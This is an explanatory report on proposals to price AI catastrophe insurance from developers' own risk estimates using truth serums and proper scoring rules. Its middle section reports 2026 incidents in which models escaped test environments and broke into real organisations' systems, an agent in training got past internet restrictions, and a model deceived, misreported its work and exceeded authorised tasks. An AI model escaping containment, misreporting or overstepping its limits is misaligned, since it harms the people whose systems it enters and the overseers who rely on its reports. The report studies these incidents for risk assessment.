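# Peer prediction and truth serums for eliciting AI developers' own estimates of catastrophe risk

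## The proposal to price AI catastrophe cover from developers' own reports

Peer prediction and truth serums are rules for paying survey respondents when nobody can check their answers against the facts. Each payment depends on how a respondent's answer compares with everyone else's. The designer chooses the comparison so that a person who expects the others to be honest earns most, on average, by being honest too. Drazen Prelec published the best-known of these rules, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004.

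Twenty years later, Cristian Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, suggested an unusual use for it. A government would insure developers, the companies that train the most advanced AI models, against catastrophes, meaning AI-caused losses too large for the developer or any private insurer to pay. It would charge each developer a premium that rises with the risk, and it would estimate that risk from a paid survey of experts. The developers, who have the closest view of the danger, would be among the respondents and so would help set the price of their own cover.

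### Why a premium, and why it has to track risk

The threat of a lawsuit deters carelessness only up to the value of the careless party's assets. Lawyers and economists call a party judgment-proof when it could not pay for the harm it might do. A hypothetical developer with $20 billion in assets and a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in damage creates $10 billion a year in expected harm. Its own expected loss is at most $200 million a year, because no court can collect more than the company has. A safety measure that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would save the public $5 billion a year in expected harm but save the developer only $100 million, so a developer that considers only its own finances would turn it down.

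Insurance can close part of this gap, since an insurer charges in advance for a loss that the company could never pay afterwards. But private insurers have limited capacity. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the ceiling on commercial cover for any one company at about $20 billion, and the cover on sale for AI is far smaller. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

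Governments have filled such gaps before. Under the Price-Anderson Act, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an American nuclear accident, nuclear power companies jointly cover a second layer of about $13 billion, and the government covers a third layer. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues recommend a similar structure for AI in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026).

The nuclear precedent also shows how a badly designed fee can fail to encourage safety. The government set its fee for each plant by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. As Trout points out, an operator could lower that fee only by designing a smaller plant, not by running it more carefully. The hypothetical developer would adopt the safety measure if doing so cut its premium from $10 billion to $5 billion. With a flat premium, it would pay $10 billion and have no more reason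 to adopt the measure than it had under liability alone.

So somebody has to estimate each developer's risk. A government agency could try, but Trout expects the work to be expensive and expects the agency to know less than the well-funded companies it insures. He also rejects an alternative from the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who would have courts add punitive damages in smaller cases where the harm is correlated with an uninsurable risk. Trout thinks this may violate the constitutional right to due process and that suitable smaller cases may be hard to find. He also thinks courts would estimate the correlation badly, which might lead developers to invest in good lawyers rather than in safety.

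### The scheme step by step

The programme would be compulsory for any developer that trains a model above a threshold of effective compute. Trout defines effective compute as the number of calculations used in training, multiplied by a factor for how efficient the algorithms have become. The developer would pay a premium, which he calls an indemnity fee, for every training run, and the fee would depend on the run's effective compute.

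Pricing a risk requires estimates of the loss and its probability. An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate how bad each disaster scenario would be. The probabilities would come from a regular survey, perhaps yearly, and the fee scale would stay fixed between surveys. Trout's sample question is how likely disaster D is within time t, for an AI trained on compute x. A developer that skipped the last survey could not train a new frontier model in the current period, and a developer that had answered several surveys in a row might get a small discount.

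Most of those surveyed would be independent experts who pay no premium and have no stake in the result. Insurers and government bodies could join where they have no conflict of interest. The agency would pay everyone surveyed using the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the respondents collectively predicted. It could raise the payments to encourage more effort.

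The survey aims to elicit each respondent's signal, meaning private information that shifts their estimate of the risk. An example would be an unpublished test in which a model got much further with a cyberattack than its makers expected. Under the truth serum, honest reporting is a truthful equilibrium, which means that honesty is each respondent's best reply if the others are honest. Trout acknowledges that respondents must have no other reason to lie and must believe that a large enough majority will tell the truth. Prelec's result also assumes a common prior, which Trout's short paper does not discuss. This means that all respondents started from the same beliefs and differ only in their signals. Two experts who have read all the same evidence and still disagree about AI risk do not fit that assumption.

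The proposal includes three safeguards for the survey: developers caught colluding would pay heavy fines, whistleblowers would receive modest rewards, and participants could not poll the experts shortly before the government does. The payments depend on the ban on polling. Each respondent has to predict what the others will answer, and the method works only if that prediction draws on the respondent's own information about the risk. Someone who had seen a recent poll could predict the answers without knowing anything about AI.

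Part of the money would go back to the industry. Developers would choose safety research projects to support, and the government would top up their contributions, adding more for projects with more contributors. Trout also wants an expiry date, or some other way to shift the burden to private companies as they become able to carry it.

He concedes that "insurance" is the wrong word for cover against disasters that would also destroy the state, because the government could not pay either. The premium is then simply a tax on dangerous activity, meant only to change behaviour, so it would have no other benefit if the probability used to set it were wrong.

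### The case for asking the developers

Trout's strongest argument is that a probability is much safer for a developer to share than the evidence behind it. To assess a developer's risk independently, a regulator would need to see test results, security arrangements and perhaps the model itself, and each disclosure adds to what could be leaked or stolen. A developer that has found a dangerous capability can raise its estimate from 1% to 3% without telling anyone what it found or how to reproduce it. If the developer reports honestly, the government learns what it needs to set the premium.

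He also expects the survey to cost less than a corps of inspectors and to draw on more knowledge. Inspectors find only what they look for, while respondents who earn more for informative answers have a reason to look for things the agency never thought of. People at rival companies, universities and insurers also each know different things. Developers would learn from the questions which dangers raise their fees. And a company may find an estimate more legitimate if it had a say in it than if it came from an agency the company regards as ignorant.

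None of this helps if the developer lies, and it has an obvious reason to understate the risk. Trout gives two answers. The first is to increase the truth-serum payments dramatically, until the reward for honesty outweighs the saving on the premium. He offers no figures, so it is unclear whether an affordable payment would be enough. The second is to leave a developer's estimate out of the calculation of its own fee, so that its report affects only what its competitors pay. Trout compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma, because the developers would all pay less if they all reported low, but each has a reason to push up its rivals' fees by reporting high, which does not guarantee that its report is honest.

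Trout also adds a majority of independent experts, which should persuade everyone that most answers will be honest. This is in tension with his main argument, because the more independent experts there are, the less a developer's private knowledge counts in the pooled estimate, unless the agency weights some answers more heavily. Trout does not specify how the agency would combine the answers.

The sample question has a similar problem because it covers any AI trained on compute x. A careful developer and a reckless one that use the same compute would therefore pay nearly the same fee. This is close to the nuclear formula he criticises, except that it uses compute instead of power output. Such an industry-wide fee could still encourage joint safety research, which is the purpose of the matching fund. To reward one company for being careful, the survey would need a question that names it.

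### What became of the proposal

Trout treated the truth serum as provisional from the start. In the 2024 paper he called for more tests and cited only one study of the truth serum, by Weaver and Prelec in 2013. After a workshop accepted the paper, he advertised for a collaborator with graduate-level training in mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules to produce a desired behaviour. He described the Bayesian truth serum as his current best guess, doubted that a ready-made mechanism existed, and hoped to follow the theory with an experiment. The problem was still unsolved in a later call for research fellows, MATS's *Cristian Trout*. There he plans a federal backstop for disasters costing more than about $10 billion, suggests adapting prediction markets or peer prediction to forecast the losses, and calls the forecasting "the critical challenge" of the design.

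His emphasis had shifted by December 2025, when he published *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* The article considers when insurers make an industry safer than liability alone would, and it favours a dedicated private institution for frontier AI. The government would require a few leading developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover each for named catastrophic risks, and would bar them from buying it from their own subsidiaries. Ideally, the developers would then form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they could not agree on one, the government would force insurance companies to form a joint pool.

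A mutual is another answer to the problem of private information. Trout suggests that developers could lend it their engineers, as nuclear companies have done, so that people who understand the systems would help price them. Some historical evidence supports him. A 1981 analysis of American nuclear insurers' premiums implied that the insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 reactor-years. The government's estimate had been once in 20,000, and the later accident record supported the insurers' figure. But those insurers stood to lose money if they set the price too low, whereas a developer filling in a survey gains from a low price.

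The same article revises Trout's view of the judgment-proof problem. He asked which companies could survive a $20 billion liability and concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while many start-ups plausibly could not. He was surprised to find that other distortions mattered more, including the race for market share and young companies' overconfidence. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, lists judgment-proofness as one of five reasons why developers take too little care. His figures for the start-ups date from mid-2025 and are already out of date. He also chose $20 billion because private insurance stops there, whereas the 2024 scheme was for losses above that amount, and a company that can absorb $20 billion may still be unable to cover a $1 trillion loss.

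Trout has not withdrawn the idea of a government premium. In the December article he still expects a well-designed backstop to work like a tax on uninsurable risk. He mentions prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, as one possible way to set the price, but writes that "considerable work remains to make these viable". He now sets a lower standard for private insurers. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can price AI safety risk in a way that encourages developers to reduce it. Trout replies that even crude premiums, based on a company's size and the scale of its deployment, would discourage excessive activity. That may be true, but the 2024 scheme was meant to reward care, and such premiums would not. Trout also has an interest in the subject, because by the time both later articles appeared he worked for the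 Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the AI insurance market, though he states that he finished the research before he joined and that the company did not fund it.

Nobody appears to have developed the survey scheme further, tested it on developers or published a detailed criticism of it by October 2026. Other writers have gone in different directions:

- Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would make AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage, so that each has a reason to watch the others.
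- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which pass extreme losses to investors. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge tied to a standard assessment of its safety practices.
- Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, would copy the American terrorism insurance programme, in which the Treasury describes an imaginary attack each year and insurers must estimate the losses.

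The terrorism exercise already runs every year and is cheap. Carpenter and colleagues put the programme's outlays at $4 million to $7 million a year and its response rate at 90% or more. However, it estimates only the cost of a disaster, not its likelihood. It could replace the agency's part of Trout's calculation, but the survey would still be needed to estimate the probability.

Any version of the proposal backed by public money would struggle to win political support. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares several structures for insuring AI catastrophes and finds that a government backstop has the greatest capacity to cover extreme losses but the weakest political prospects in the near term, because no AI disaster has yet pushed governments to act.

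### Collusion, underreporting and missing outcomes

If a government adopted the survey anyway, the few companies that train frontier models would all save money if they all reported low risk estimates. Fines and whistleblower rewards can punish agreements that can be proved, but they do little about companies that underreport in their common interest without discussing it. A payment rule that depends on comparing reports therefore has to withstand collusion among a very small group.

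A developer can gain from underreporting its risk without colluding with anyone. If the potential loss is $1 trillion and the premium equals the expected loss, each tenth of a percentage point the developer takes off the estimated probability saves it $1 billion. Either the reward for honesty must exceed that saving, or the developer's report must not affect its own premium.

AI catastrophes are also too rare for an insurer to correct its estimates from claims. A home insurer that misjudges the risk of fire learns of its mistake when claims come in. An insurer of AI catastrophes may wait decades for a single claim, and the worst catastrophes would leave nobody alive to settle it. The truth serum avoids the need for outcomes by scoring answers against other answers, but this can at best make people report what they believe. If the experts and developers are sincerely wrong, the government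 will still pay them for honest answers, and the premium it charges will be wrong.

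## What developers know about their risk that outsiders do not

Events in 2026 gave good evidence that developers know things about their risk that nobody else does. In July, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into the computer systems of three organisations during tests. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed. A government that surveyed only the victims and their insurers that month would have learned nothing about the breaches. Insurers see little of this kind of risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the risk from frontier AI agents "largely unpriced and invisible". It cites one survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses claimed to have mature controls on autonomous agents.

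### Six kinds of private information

A developer's private information includes test results on unreleased models, its internal use of AI, near misses, security weaknesses, training plans and the judgement of its staff. For most of these, a case from 2026 gives some idea of how long a developer can know something before telling outsiders.

Developers test a model well before anyone else can use it. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it was authorized to do. The public learned this on 28 September, when OpenAI shelved the release, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The press accounts do not date the tests, so it is unclear how long OpenAI had the results. If OpenAI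 had dropped the model without giving a reason, outsiders might never have learned of the results.

Some models never reach the public. On 14 August, Anthropic published a Risk Report, its periodic assessment of the dangers of its own models, and revealed an internal model called Model 2 that it has no plans to release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report covered events only up to 15 July, so Anthropic had known about the model for at least 30 days before revealing it. Outsiders also cannot see how much a company relies on such a model. Anthropic has said that its staff used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, heavily for coding and generating data. If a model used this heavily sabotaged the work, it could affect whatever the company built with it.

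Near misses are incidents that did limited harm but could have done much more. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found its own three breaches only because of this disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained access to real systems. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained a company's credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data. Anthropic saw the first signs on 23 July and published its findings a week later, but the earliest incidents dated back to April.

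OpenAI took longer to report a breach in Australia. On 19 June, Australian time, one of its internal agents broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. The agent read non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs, but the company did not notify the responsible agency until 10 September, at least 29 days later. It told the government that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government was also slow to act. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for tip-offs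 from the public, where staff noticed the message a day and a half later, and the agency took the portal offline on 15 September.

A security weakness can stay private for longer still, sometimes with good reason, because announcing it before it is fixed invites people to exploit it. Anthropic runs filters that are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that these filters were off for 133 million conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in the August Risk Report. If Anthropic discovered the gap only when it closed it in April, it waited about four months to disclose it. This case supports Trout's argument that a probability is safer to share than the evidence behind it, because Anthropic could have raised its risk estimate in April without revealing which filter was missing.

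Training plans matter because Trout would charge a premium for every run. The closest dated case involves a run that had already started. On 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI got past the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, and it reported the incident on 25 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It then paused other work with its most powerful models. Outsiders learned of the incident five days late, and they know much less about runs that have not started. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI intends to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as the one it shelved, but outsiders mostly have to guess the size and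 timing of a planned run.

Developers rely more on staff judgement as tests become less informative. In February 2026, Anthropic rated as very low the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research. It argued that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had reached the top of the scale on most relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out. METR, which evaluates AI models, published its review on 8 May, so outsiders waited roughly three months for an independent opinion on that judgement.

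### What developers discover late or never disclose

For part of this time the developers didn't know about these problems either. An honest answer to a government survey at the end of June would have left out both the April breaches and the Medicare incident, because the companies had not found them yet. Anthropic also failed to notice for most of a year that its filters were off. Paying developers to be honest does not help here unless it also gets them to search their own records, and a premium that rises with what they find discourages them from searching.

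The public record also contains only what somebody eventually disclosed. The intervals above therefore leave out weaknesses that developers are still keeping secret, and probably understate how long private information usually stays private. Rai notes OpenAI's warning that its review could uncover further incidents. Most of the dates on which a company learned something come from the company itself. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, but it may have known about it earlier.

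Nobody can use the record to rank developers, either. OpenAI and Anthropic account for every case above, but Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) also lists Meta and Google among the companies whose agents breached hundreds of corporate and government systems this year. Anthropic and OpenAI may have had more incidents than their rivals, or they may have looked harder and published more. An agency that set premiums by counting public incidents would penalise companies for being open. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce this problem, but developers still could not report incidents they had not found.

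### How developers state risk

Developers publish their overall judgements of risk in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic used almost the same phrase for Claude Opus 4.6. In August 2026 it raised its rating for misalignment, meaning harm from a model that acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the rating for known chemical and biological weapons also got worse, after the company disclosed the missing filters. Neither rating went above "low".

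These words show which way the company thinks the risk is moving, but they are of little use for setting a premium. A yearly probability of 1% calls for a premium ten times as high as a probability of 0.1%, and a reasonable person could call either probability low. A change from "very low" to "low" might mean that Anthropic thinks the risk has doubled or that it has grown twentyfold.

Developers also sort models by capability threshold. OpenAI announced in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning roughly that it could find unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human help. This threshold describes what the model can do, but the chance of a catastrophe also depends on who can use the model and what stops them. In the Harvard Gazette, the computer scientist Stephen Casper argues that a developer that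 keeps control of its model and applies all known safeguards can make it very, though not perfectly, secure against misuse. He expects a major AI-enabled terrorist attack to come from a poorly safeguarded model or one that anyone can download. A highly capable model with good safeguards might therefore deserve a lower premium than a weaker one without them.

Anthropic's IPO filing uses the strongest language, warning investors that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity". However, companies list risks in such filings partly for legal protection. Gulf News' *We asked Claude if Anthropic’s AI could be a ‘catastrophic risk’* notes that a risk's appearance in a filing does not show how likely it is.

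As of October 2026, no developer appears to have published a numerical probability of catastrophe for any particular model. The survey would ask companies for an estimate they may never have made, even privately.

### From facts to a probability

The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a result from the August report. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic knew this first and presumably understands the test better than anyone else. But there is no established way to work out how much a gain of eight percentage points on that test should raise the probability of a catastrophe next year, and Anthropic's engineers have had no more practice at it than anyone else.

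The 2026 incidents pose the same problem, because people read them in opposite ways. Anthropic regards its three breaches as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The test environment should have had no internet connection, and the models were told that it had none. Anthropic found "cautious optimism" in its newest model stopping when it realised the target was real, whereas Opus 4.7 carried on, but it cautioned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, takes the industry's recent incidents as evidence that AI agents trained to maximise reward may really try to undermine human control. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that cases such as Hugging Face show little sign of agents acting of their own volition, although it accepts that the tools can do terrible damage. The article claims no special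 expertise in AI, but its demand to see the assumptions and mathematics behind any precise-looking probability is fair.

Access to the private facts does not settle such disagreements either. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for its review of the February report, but METR (2026) still concluded that the report did not adequately support the "very low" rating. METR criticised the rigour of the reasoning from the evidence to the rating, but did not claim that the true risk was high. A developer has no obvious advantage over an informed outsider in that reasoning.

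Developers therefore have better facts, but nobody, including the independent experts in Trout's survey, has a track record of turning such facts into a probability of catastrophe. This weakens the case for asking developers for a probability, because their answer would also depend on a judgement they may be no better at making than other people. An agency could instead ask for the facts, such as how many breaches a company has found or whether its filters are running. An inspector can check those answers, but the company would have to reveal details that it could keep secret if it gave only a probability.

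### Whose estimate the firm would report

A company does not hold beliefs the way a person does, so somebody would have to decide whose estimate to collect. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee is a strong candidate because it has the final say on whether the company releases a model, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). Christiano joined that committee in September 2026 and at the same time published his own estimates in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He puts the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

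Christiano's numbers would be a poor substitute for OpenAI's answer to the survey. They cover AI from every company, and his statement cites public evidence, as you would expect from someone only just joining the board. He also says the figures are "not a claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates". In the same statement, he asks the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, which is hard to reconcile with setting a premium by what developers say they believe.

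The safety team is closest to the evidence, but its usual job is to decide whether a model is good enough to release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". A team can apply a standard like that for years without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Its members may also disagree with the company's official view. In September, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026), less than a month after the company had rated its misalignment risk as low. The two statements may be consistent, since the rating covered Anthropic's existing models and the researcher was talking about AI in general, but a badly worded survey question could elicit either one.

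The chief executive can speak for the company but has the most at stake in the premium. Chief executives may also sincerely underestimate their company's risk, given the overconfidence that Trout sees in young companies. A founder can believe that AI is very dangerous and still overrate how well his own company will handle it, and the premium should reflect the company's own risk. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, has given a public estimate of 25%, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts with an expert panel's 2% by 2050. His higher estimate does not rule out overconfidence about Anthropic itself.

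Trout's proposal does not specify who would answer for a developer or who would keep the truth-serum payment. If the company does both, it will weigh the payment against the saving on its premium. The agency could instead question employees and pay them personally. Employees don't pay the premium, and a payment far too small to influence a company might matter to them. But many of them own shares in the company, and all of them would have to trust the agency not to show their answers to their employer.

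## Theory: scoring forecasts against outcomes, and why catastrophe defeats it

The agency needs a payment that makes honesty most profitable, no matter who answers for the developer. For everyday events, proper scoring rules have solved this problem since the 1950s. Under such a rule, the payment for a forecast depends on the outcome, and its expected value is highest when the forecast is honest. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the quadratic rule to Brier in 1950 and the logarithmic rule to Good in 1952.

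### How the two rules reward honesty

Suppose an expert believes that a company has a 30% chance of a serious security breach this year. Call her belief p and the probability she reports r. The quadratic rule pays 1 − (1 − r)² if the breach happens and 1 − r² if it does not, multiplied by a sum that the agency chooses, the payment scale. Her expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

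She cannot change p(1 − p), which depends only on what she believes. The last term is the squared distance between her report and her belief, so a lie in either direction lowers her average payment. On a scale of $100, if she believes 30% and reports it, she earns $51 if the breach happens and $91 if it does not, or $79 on average. If she reports 10% instead, she earns $19 or $99, or $75 on average.

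The logarithmic rule pays the scale b times ln r if the breach happens, and b times ln(1 − r) if it does not. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so the agency adds a fixed fee. Leaving out the fee, her expected payment is

b[p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)]

As the reported probability r rises, the expected payment changes at the rate b[p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r)], where p is the forecaster's actual estimate and b is the scale of the payment. This rate is positive when r is below p, zero when they are equal and negative when r is above p, so the expected payment is highest when the forecaster reports honestly. For example, with a scale of $100 and a fixed fee of $300, a forecaster who believes the probability is 30% and reports it earns about $180 if the event happens and $264 if it doesn't, for an expected payment of $239. Reporting 10% instead would lower the expected payment to $224.

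Both results hold whatever anyone else reports, but a truth serum's guarantees do not. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2025) therefore recommends scoring against the truth whenever it is available.

The derivations assume that the expert cares only about her average payment. A risk-averse expert would accept a lower average payment in exchange for a safer income, and *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that the quadratic rule is then no longer proper. Suppose the expert has no other income and values money by its square root, so that $100 is worth only twice as much to her as $25. Under the quadratic rule, her best report is about 35% when she believes 30%, and about 3.6% when she believes 1%. An agency could adjust the payments to correct for this if it knew exactly how she valued money, but it would rarely know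 this.

She also needs a single probability in mind. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) notes that the classical rules are designed for such "precise" forecasters. Someone who can only say that the risk lies between 0.1% and 3% has no single honest number to report.

### Payment after a catastrophe

Suppose the question is about an AI catastrophe that would leave nobody able to pay the expert, or leave her unable to collect. She can then benefit only from the payment she gets if no catastrophe happens, 1 − r², which is largest when r is zero. The logarithmic rule has the same problem, because ln(1 − r) is also largest at r = 0. An expert who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 20% would both maximize their expected payment by reporting zero risk.

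The distortion remains even if she has some chance of collecting. If p is her believed risk of catastrophe and q is her chance of being paid after one, her best report under either rule is pq/(pq + 1 − p). If she believes the risk is 1% and has a 10% chance of collecting, she should report about 0.1%, and a premium based on that report would be about a tenth of what it should be. To correct for this, the agency would need to know q, which is another private belief and varies between respondents.

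Lehmann treats this as a separate class of problem. He sorts questions that the person asking cannot check straight away into four classes:

- Only the respondent can ever observe the answer, as with side effects in a drug trial. He also puts forecasts for the distant future here, because nobody involved may live to see the outcome.
- The person asking will learn the answer later, as with a forecast of next quarter's sales. Proper scoring rules work well for these.
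- The respondent observed something that has since disappeared, as an eyewitness to a crime did.
- The outcome would make the reward worthless. His examples are the bankruptcy of the firm that pays the respondent, and global catastrophes.

A low chance of being scored does not by itself change which report pays best. If the agency scored one forecast in ten, chosen at random, every expected payment would shrink to a tenth, so the best report would stay the same. A catastrophe is different because the chance of payment depends on the outcome the respondent is forecasting.

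Payments could continue after some catastrophes in Trout's sense. The government and most independent experts would survive a $1 trillion loss, so the agency could still pay the experts. But a developer whose model had caused the loss might no longer exist as a company, even if the government compensated the victims. This kind of scoring therefore works worst for developers, the respondents with the best private information.

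### Weak incentives for rare events

Even if everyone could collect, the payments would give them little reason to be accurate about small probabilities. Take an expert who believes the risk is 1% and reports 2%. Under the quadratic rule she loses (0.02 − 0.01)², or 0.01% of the payment scale. Under the logarithmic rule she loses

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.02) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.98) ≈ 0.0031

or about 0.3% of the scale. If the scale is $1 million, doubling the risk costs her $100 under the first rule and about $3,100 under the second. The quadratic rule treats the step from 1% to 2% exactly like the step from 50% to 51%, although the smaller probabilities imply premiums that differ by a factor of two.

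*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that all proper scoring rules reward an expert for reporting what she believes, but some reward her more than others for the effort of gathering information first. A developer that had to search months of test logs to move its estimate from 2% to 1% would be unlikely to do so for $100.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, prefer logarithmic scoring for extreme risks because it is more sensitive at low probabilities. It also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. A forecasting tournament can apply that penalty to points, but an agency cannot collect an infinite sum under a contract. Once the agency caps the penalty, a report of 0.01% may cost no more after a catastrophe than a report of 0.1%, while it earns slightly more in every year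 without one. The cap brings back the incentive to report too low, in the range where underreporting does the most damage.

### Outcomes that come too late

A question about the next 30 years may take 30 years to settle. At a discount rate of 5%, a payment due then is worth 23% of its face value today, and the developer may have merged or closed in the meantime. Late feedback can also make forecasts worse. Karger and colleagues cite Tetlock's finding that accuracy fell fastest among experts attached to one big theory who made five-year forecasts in their own field. Tetlock thought these experts felt less accountable when the answer was a long way off.

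Asking about one year at a time lets forecasters be paid sooner, but the outcome will almost always be "no catastrophe". The chance of 30 years without a catastrophe is 74% if the yearly risk is 1%, and 55% if it is 2%. Thirty such years would therefore be weak evidence about which estimate was right, even though the higher one implies twice the insurance premium.

### Paying in advance

Paying respondents before the outcome and reclaiming some of the money afterwards fails in its simplest form. Suppose the agency pays the full quadratic reward at the start, then reclaims r² after a year without a catastrophe or (1 − r)² after a catastrophe. It cannot collect the second sum from a ruined company or a dead expert. The respondent therefore only risks having to repay r², and again reports zero.

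A less obvious schedule works on paper. The agency pays 2r − r² in advance and takes back 2r if the year passes quietly. No money moves after a catastrophe, so it does not matter whether anyone can collect. The respondent's expected gain is

2r − r² − 2r(1 − p) = p² − (r − p)²

which is highest when the report is honest. In effect the respondent receives a loan that she has to repay only if the catastrophe does not happen, and the more likely she thinks it is, the more she should want to borrow.

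This arrangement is fragile because the expected gain from an honest report is much smaller than the interest on the advance. On a scale of $1 million, someone who reports 1% receives $19,900 and repays $20,000 after a year without a catastrophe. If she believes the risk is 1%, her expected gain is $100, and reporting 2% would reduce that to zero. But a year's interest on $20,000 at 5% is $1,000, so unless the agency charges interest at a rate suited to each respondent, almost everyone will overstate the risk to borrow more. To benefit from the advance, she must also spend it before the catastrophe and still be able to repay it if the catastrophe never comes, which is hard over one year and much harder over 30.

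### Near misses and precursors

The agency could also score forecasts of smaller events that happen often enough to check. It might ask how many intrusions by AI agents an inspector will confirm next year, or whether a single AI failure will cause a loss above $100 million. The outcomes are known quickly, and the events are likely enough for ordinary scoring to give developers a meaningful incentive to report honestly.

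Karger and colleagues recommend groups of such early-warning questions. In their example, experts in 2015 nominated three early signs that AI was on course to disrupt white-collar work. The signs had to be closely related to the long-run outcome but not to one another, so that each added information. Karger and colleagues also suggest diagrams that split a rare disaster into a chain of likelier steps, so that forecasters don't have to judge one tiny probability directly. They cite economic models in which policymakers can replace long-run forecasts with short-run ones with acceptable losses, provided they can change course as new data arrive. A premium that the agency revises every year would meet that condition, at least until the first catastrophe.

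Scoring forecasts of a serious breach doesn't test developers' estimates of how likely a breach is to become a catastrophe. Suppose two developers each expect a 50% chance of a serious breach, but one thinks a breach has a 2% chance of becoming a catastrophe and the other thinks 0.2%. Ignoring other routes to disaster, their estimates of catastrophe are 1% and 0.1%, so their premiums should differ tenfold. Yet both honestly give the same answer to the question the agency can score. Karger and colleagues say that forecasting early-warning events helps only if those events are precursors of the disaster. Nobody has seen enough AI catastrophes to know which events are.

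A developer that had forecast few breaches could also raise its score by not looking for them, so someone else would have to count them.

### Choice-matching

Choice-matching tries to supply the missing step by tying an answer that can't be checked to a task that can be scored. In *Honesty via Choice-Matching* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019), each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and completes a side task, such as making a forecast. Part of her payment depends on her own score on the side task, and the rest on the average score of the others who chose the same multiple-choice answer. If she lies about her choice, part of her pay depends on forecasts she thinks are wrong, made by people who see the world differently.

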